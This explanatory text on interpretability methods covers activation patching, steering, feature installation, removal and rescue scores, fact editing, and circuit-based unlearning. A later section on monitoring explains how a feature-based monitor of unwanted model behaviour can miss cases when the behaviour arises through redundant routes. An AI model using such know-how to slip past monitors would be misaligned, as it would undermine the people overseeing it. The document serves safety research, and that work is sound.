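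Under random removals, the model's prediction error rose only from 2.71 to 2.84. As the search for damaging combinations ran longer, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. The decomposition therefore meets the standard for typical removals but not for the worst ones. The paper argues that complete robustness to such a search would not necessarily be desirable.

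### An order for the tests

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which looks for candidate components, from confirmatory patching, which tests a proposed circuit. Exploratory patching starts with large parts of the model, such as the residual stream at each layer, and moves on to heads and neurons. Path patching then shows which of these components affect one another directly.

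During exploration, the clean and corrupted prompts should differ in only one respect, and the experimenter should patch each component in both directions, because each direction reveals components that the other misses. To find out how the model computes an important late component's activation, the experimenter can repeat the search with that activation as the output measure, as Mueller did for Pythia-70M.

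Confirming a proposed circuit requires broader prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. For the two-name task, this means replacing all the names. The experimenter then corrupts everything outside the circuit at once, keeping only the connections the hypothesis includes, and checks whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the circuit is sufficient on those prompts, though it may not be the smallest such circuit. The test is fairer if the prompts were not used in the search.

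Claiming that a circuit is necessary also requires removing it and comparing the effect with that of removing random sets of components of the same size, and with the effect on unrelated tasks. Claiming that it is complete requires removing the same parts from the circuit and the full model and checking that the two still behave alike.

A good account of a circuit should also predict the model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the giver by detecting a repeated name, repeating the recipient's name should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two original sentences, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing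 the circuit.

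## Which measure does a safety claim need?

Safety researchers may study a model's components to get a warning before unwanted behaviour happens, to remove the behaviour, or to explain a particular response. Each use needs a different claim about the component, and evidence for one claim can be weak evidence for another. Researchers commonly make five claims about a feature linked to a behaviour.

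| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The feature tracks the behaviour | Check on new inputs that its value separates cases with the behaviour from cases without it |
| Pushing the feature causes the behaviour | Push it, and compare the value it reaches with the values it takes on ordinary inputs |
| Its ordinary values produce the behaviour | Copy its value from an input that shows the behaviour into a matched input that does not |
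| The model depends on it | Copy the value in the other direction, or restore it after damage earlier in the model |
| Editing there will change the behaviour | Make the edit, repeat it at other places, and check that the behaviour does not come back |

Che and Li (2026) set out the first four claims in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* and call them association, control, sufficiency and use. The fifth claim needs its own test because edits often work just as well at components that show no sign of carrying the behaviour.

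### Steering beyond the natural range

Steering means pushing a feature up or down while the model runs, usually by adding a vector to the residual stream. Che and Li examined two features of Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B that Ferrando and colleagues had published in 2025. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. One feature tends to be active when the prompt names a film, city, song or basketball player the model has learned nothing about, and the other when the model has learned about it. The behaviour studied is abstention, where the model says it does not know or rejects the question instead of answering.

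The unknown-entity feature distinguishes unknown entities from known ones. In randomly chosen pairs of one known and one unknown entity, it was higher for the unknown one 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Steering with the published method also raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. This method adds a vector about twice as long as the residual stream at every token from the end of the name to the end of the prompt.

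Che and Li then varied only the size of the edit. On 400 new questions, they set the feature's value only at the last token of the entity's name. Without an edit, its value there had a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7.

| Value of the feature | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of its natural range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value that published steering reaches | 49.0% |

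The natural value changed abstention by 1.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 4.2. The high value raised it by 12 points. It is fairer to compare these two figures with each other than with the 46-point effect of published steering, which also edited more tokens.

A large push can trigger the behaviour even if the model never uses the feature. Suppose a later component responds only when the feature exceeds 50. Pushing the feature to 118 would trigger the behaviour, although no ordinary input takes it above 32.

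The known-entity feature failed a different test. Asking about a video game by its common name, "Battlefield Play4Free", instead of its abbreviation, "BFP4F", raises the feature's value and makes the model more accurate. Over 500 such pairs of prompts, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole residual stream at the name's last token from the common-name prompt into the abbreviation prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the feature's value lowered it by 0.2. The useful information is therefore present at that position, but this feature does not carry it.

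To check that natural values can have an effect at all, Che and Li made a similar edit to a direction tied to refusal, and the model's behaviour did change.

### Installation, removal and rescue

To measure how much of a behaviour a feature accounts for, Che and Li pair an input that shows the behaviour, c₁, with a matched input, c₀, that shows it less. Let Z₁ and Z₀ be the feature's natural values on the two inputs, and let Y(c, z) be the behaviour on input c when the experimenter sets the feature to z. The natural contrast is

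Δ = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)].

Installation copies the feature's value from c₁ into c₀, and removal copies it the other way:

installation = E[Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

removal = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

These are denoising and noising applied to a single feature, and each score is a share of the natural contrast. Downstream rescue is a third test. The experimenter first edits an earlier part of the model so that both the feature and the behaviour change. Restoring the feature to Z₁ while leaving the earlier edit in place then shows how much of the behaviour comes back. If Y_U is the behaviour after the earlier edit and Y_UR is the behaviour after the restoration,

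rescue = E[Y_UR − Y_U] / E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U].

Che and Li measure sufficiency with the installation score. They measure use with the larger of the removal and rescue scores, because either test alone can miss a feature that the model uses, as the three example circuits show. In the rescue test on these circuits, the earlier edit switches off both A and B.

| Score for A | AND | OR | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
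| Installation | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Removal | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Rescue | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Use (the larger of removal and rescue) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

B has the same scores. The use score detects A in both AND and OR, but in OR, removing A alone does not change the output. A high use score does not mean that deleting the feature would stop the behaviour, so anyone planning a deletion needs the removal score.

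Rescue also depends on what the earlier edit disturbs. If that edit switches off only A, restoring A undoes all the damage in AND and ADD, so the score is 1 in both. In OR, the edit does no damage, so there is nothing to reverse.

### Opposite patterns in two models

Che and Li applied these tests to the two published features and to one direction in each of two models. Each direction is the average activation on unknown entities minus the average on known ones. They also tested 147 features that Marks and colleagues had linked to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. These features help the model choose "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses".

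| What they edited | Model | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | – |
| Known-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | – |
| Known–unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Agreement features | Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Llama abstained on 120 of 400 questions about known entities and on 299 of the matched questions about unknown ones. Setting the direction to its unknown-entity value on the known-entity questions raised abstentions from 120 to 280, which closes 160 of the 179-question gap. Removing the direction on the unknown-entity questions lowered abstentions only from 299 to 287. Llama's direction therefore behaves like an input to an OR.

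Gemma's direction behaves more like one input to an AND gate. Removing it lowered abstention from 86 to 61 of 148 questions, but installing it raised abstention only from 45 to 56. Gemma's abstention depends partly on the direction, but the direction's ordinary values are not enough to reproduce the behaviour.

The low scores for the two published features are uncertain. With only 148 pairs, the confidence interval for installing the unknown-entity feature runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the feature could still account for about a third of the contrast.

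The result for the agreement features is convincing because Che and Li tested the features on nouns that were not used to select them, and random sets of features with similar firing rates had much smaller effects. But the set contains 147 features across six places in a very small model, whereas the other rows each test a single feature or direction, and copying more of the residual stream generally raises the scores.

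### What these scores leave open

Che and Li caution that self-repair could make removal and rescue scores too low. This might explain part of Llama's 0.07 and the weak rescue in both models.

They also edited the two directions at only one token, but the model may compute its familiarity with an entity across several tokens and layers. Llama's low removal score means the model doesn't need the direction's value at that token, though it may still depend on the same direction elsewhere.

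The third caveat is about the update rule, the procedure that writes a new value into the model. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which computes feature values from an activation, and a decoder, which turns each feature back into a direction in the residual stream. For the agreement features, one rule added the required change along the decoder's directions, and the encoder then read back values slightly off target. A second rule searched for a change that brought the encoder's values almost exactly to the targets.

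| Update rule | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add along the decoder's directions | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Match the encoder's readings | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

The second rule was more accurate on feature values but reproduced the behaviour less well. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the encoder's output, and the two rules change the stream differently. A count of right answers would not have shown the difference, because both rules gave the model the right verb preference on about 99% of pairs.

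Natural values can also combine into an unnatural state, as in the earlier disc example. Che and Li therefore treat each score as evidence about a particular feature, place, token and update rule.

### Adding and deleting a direction

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, tested a direction in Llama 3.3 70B both by pushing the model's activations along it and by deleting it. The model received 100 writing requests with a mildly unsuitable tone or emphasis, and on 42 of them it asked a clarifying question instead of doing the task. This behaviour is harmless, but the same experiments would apply to a harmful one.

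A linear classifier that read the residual stream just before the response began predicted which would happen with a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where chance is 0.5. The same kind of classifier reached 0.72 on a much smaller Llama model that had not written the responses, so some of the signal comes from certain prompts being more ambiguous than others.

Jalal-Kamali then subtracted the average activation on the other prompts from the average on prompts that led to a question, and added the resulting direction to layer 40 at every token. On 50 test prompts, the model asked a question 40% of the time without a push, 0% with the strongest negative push and 86% with the strongest positive one. The strongest push had a length of 12, about the same as the typical length of the residual stream at that layer (12.1). Jalal-Kamali describes the direction as sufficient, but by Che and Li's standard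 this result establishes only control, because the experiment did not test the direction's ordinary values.

The deletion test supports a stronger claim. Deleting the direction at all 80 layers reduced the number of questions from 21 to 9 on one set of 50 prompts and from 23 to 5 on the other. The direction deleted for each set was calculated from the prompts in the other set. Deleting a random direction left 19 and 23 questions. The behaviour therefore depends largely on the direction, though some cases remain without it.

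The random direction is a fairly easy control to beat because deleting it removes very little from the residual stream. The stream has 8,192 dimensions in this model, so a random direction typically accounts for only about 0.13 of a vector of length 12.1. Even so, deleting it changed the wording of most responses. A harder control would be an unrelated direction that contributes as much to the stream as the fitted one. The deletion also sets the component along the direction to zero, which may be outside its natural range, and it acts on every layer, so it cannot show where in the model the direction matters.

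### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Meng, Bau and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where to edit facts. They found large effects in early-to-middle MLP blocks, so their editing method, ROME, changes one weight matrix in one of those blocks. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the tracing result for a fact predicts where an edit to that fact will work.

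They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they compared two numbers. The first was how much of the correct answer's lost probability came back when they restored the MLP blocks around that layer, as a share of the loss. The second was how much an edit at that layer raised the probability of a chosen false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

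At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

One reason is that ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing did little better in harder settings. They tried four editing methods on five kinds of edit, including erasing a known fact, where knowing its location ought to help most. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

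They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. An edit at one layer can then override what other layers have written. Tracing shows where the model carries a fact during a run, while a successful edit shows where changing the weights can override it.

### What later studies found

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) showed that the reverse inference fails too. Earlier researchers had made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because their activations best separated true answers from false ones. The same simple edit had much less effect on random heads, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were special.

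Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for any given set of heads. With the best edit, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but so did many random sets of 16. Editing a single head worked as well as the full fine-tuning for five of 24 heads chosen at random, and none of those five was good at separating true answers from false ones. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited component normally produces the behaviour, unless the best edits to other components fail.

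The relation between tracing and editing also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation across layers between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream, where editing worked over a much wider range of layers. Even the 0.98 correlation does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares profiles across layers, while they tried to predict editing success for each fact.

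Unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained model, raises the same question. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that finding and changing specific parameters removes unwanted knowledge effectively, and concluded that the assumption does not hold.

Location may still matter when the aim is to erase knowledge and not just to change the model's answers. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They let those details change only certain randomly chosen weights, so they knew where the information was. They then scored how well each unlearning method targeted those weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

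The best existing method scored 0.515 on email addresses, even though it was good at stopping the model from revealing them. A simple method that was given the right weights scored 0.915. Boglioni and colleagues then trained each model further on other people's details and asked again for the information it was supposed to have lost. The model treated with the simple method leaked the fewest email addresses. For phone and licence numbers, the best existing method prevented leaks just as well.

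The difference from editing facts may come from the goal. Overriding a fact only requires the model to give a new answer, so the old information can remain and later training can bring it back. But Boglioni and colleagues forced their models to store information in known places. Ordinary training may spread it more widely. If so, there might be no small set of weights to find. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) points to a separate difficulty, which is how much structure the unwanted knowledge shares with knowledge the model should keep.

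### Unlearning with AND and OR gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, use gates to deal with shared components. The same researchers had sorted connections in GPT-2 small into AND, OR and ADDER gates. Their unlearning method has four steps:

1. Find a circuit for the knowledge to forget and another for a skill to keep, and label the gates in each by combining noising and denoising.
2. Write each circuit as a logical formula, in which a neuron is "true" if training should leave it alone and "false" if training should change it.
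3. Run a solver that looks for values that break the first circuit and preserve the second.
4. Fine-tune the "false" neurons to forget. Then fine-tune any neurons with no consistent value, called conflict neurons, to forget the knowledge and keep the skill at the same time.

The gates determine which neurons need to change. Suppose the unwanted answer needs either A or B, and the useful skill needs both B and D. Removing the unwanted answer requires changing both A and B, but preserving the skill requires leaving B alone, so B is a conflict neuron. If the unwanted answer instead needed both A and B, changing A would be enough and there would be no conflict. These cases could not be told apart from a list of important neurons without the gates.

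ADDER gates fit neither pattern exactly, so as a precaution the method changes every input to an ADDER in the circuit to be forgotten and keeps every input to an ADDER in the circuit to be preserved.

In one test, the new method removed knowledge useful for cyberattacks from a 7-billion-parameter model while preserving its ability to judge whether a text is positive or negative. Accuracy on the cyberattack questions fell from 55.5% to 26.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. WAGLE, a strong competing method that also selects which weights to change, reached 29.2%. Accuracy at judging whether a text is positive or negative was 91% with the new method and 77% with WAGLE.

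The method preserved the skill it was meant to protect much better than the rest of the model. Average accuracy on unrelated tasks fell from 62.4% to 38.8%, almost the same as with WAGLE. The method also changed 58% of the model's parameters, and about 44% of neurons were conflict neurons, compared with 4% that were used only for the knowledge to be forgotten. The main follow-up tests varied the training objectives and the choice of neurons but not the gate labels, so they do not show how much the gates contributed.

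### Locations go out of date

The gate method finds its circuits once, before training starts, which its inventors acknowledge as a limitation. A follow-up study, *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tracked circuits during the fine-tuning of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The circuits moved, even for tasks the models already did well. Attention components changed much more than MLP components.

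They then trained Mistral-7B on a task while trying to preserve another, updating either every component, only the 800 components in the task's original circuit, or 800 random components. On arithmetic, updating the original circuit worked better than updating everything, but no better than updating the random set. The benefit seems to come from changing fewer parameters, whichever ones they are.

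Selecting components using the circuit found after an unrestricted round of training improved results. This suggests the circuit found before training was out of date, but the fix is impractical because it requires training the model first.

Localisation may look better in published unlearning work because that work mostly removes factual knowledge, which depends heavily on MLP blocks. The study compared removing hazardous biology knowledge with removing the ability to continue repeated sequences, which depends on attention heads. The table shows how much each model forgot, measured as 1 minus its accuracy on the task.

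| Components updated | Biology knowledge | Repeated sequences |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.685 | 0.873 |
| Random set | 0.716 | 0.952 |
| Original circuit | 0.736 | 0.955 |

Even for biology, choosing the original circuit instead of a random set added only 0.02. The lesson is to repeat the localisation as training proceeds. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) likewise uses the initial location as one input when choosing which parameters to update, and studies whether that choice should change later.

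### Monitoring

A monitor only has to predict the behaviour, so a feature that tracks the behaviour may be enough, whether or not the model uses it. The safety claim needs evidence that the monitor is accurate on new inputs like those it will be used on, with accuracy measured again after any further training.

High accuracy may not be enough when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a classifier catches 87% of cases and wrongly flags 13% of harmless prompts. If the behaviour occurs on 100 of 10,000 prompts, the classifier will flag 87 of those and 1,287 harmless ones, so only about 6% of its warnings will be right.

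Redundancy matters for monitoring too. In the OR circuit, a monitor that reads only A misses every case in which B alone produces the behaviour. If all the test inputs switch on both A and B, the monitor looks perfect. The test set therefore needs examples in which the behaviour arises in different ways.

### Removing a behaviour

Deleting a feature is worthwhile only if the behaviour depends on it, so the removal score is the relevant one. Llama's removal score of 0.07 shows that deleting the direction at the entity's last token would barely affect whether the model abstains. A developer who saw only the installation score of 0.89 might expect the deletion to stop the model from abstaining.

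A high removal score is still not enough on its own. Several tests address different ways in which a removal can fail:

- **Backups.** Remove suspected duplicates together, and repeat the search on the edited model to look for new routes to the behaviour.
- **Side effects.** Measure other tasks as well, and check the specificity gap.
- **Recovery.** Train the edited model a little more and check whether the behaviour returns, as Boglioni and colleagues did.

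If the aim is to change the behaviour by editing weights, it makes sense to try several locations directly instead of relying on a score from the unedited model.

### Explaining why a model acted as it did

An explanation of a particular response is the most demanding claim, because it concerns what the model did on that input. Steering is poor evidence for it, since steering strongly may change the output through routes that the model did not use for that response. Installation, removal and rescue with natural values are better, but their scores are averages over many inputs and may not apply to that response.

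Che and Li's results for Gemma show how large this gap can be. The removal score of 0.61 means that removing the direction's value eliminated 61% of the difference in abstention between known and unknown entities, not that 61% of the abstentions depended on the direction. Gemma abstained on 86 questions about unknown entities. After the removal, it answered 28 of these and still abstained on the other 58, while 3 other questions changed from answers to abstentions. In Pearl's terms, the estimated probability of necessity is 28/86, or about one third.

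To explain one response, an experimenter should therefore rerun that prompt with the feature set to its value on a matched prompt. If the response changes, it depended on the feature's value in that comparison. If it does not change, the feature may have played no part, or another component may have taken over, as with the second assassin. Checking how later components change after the edit can help distinguish these cases.
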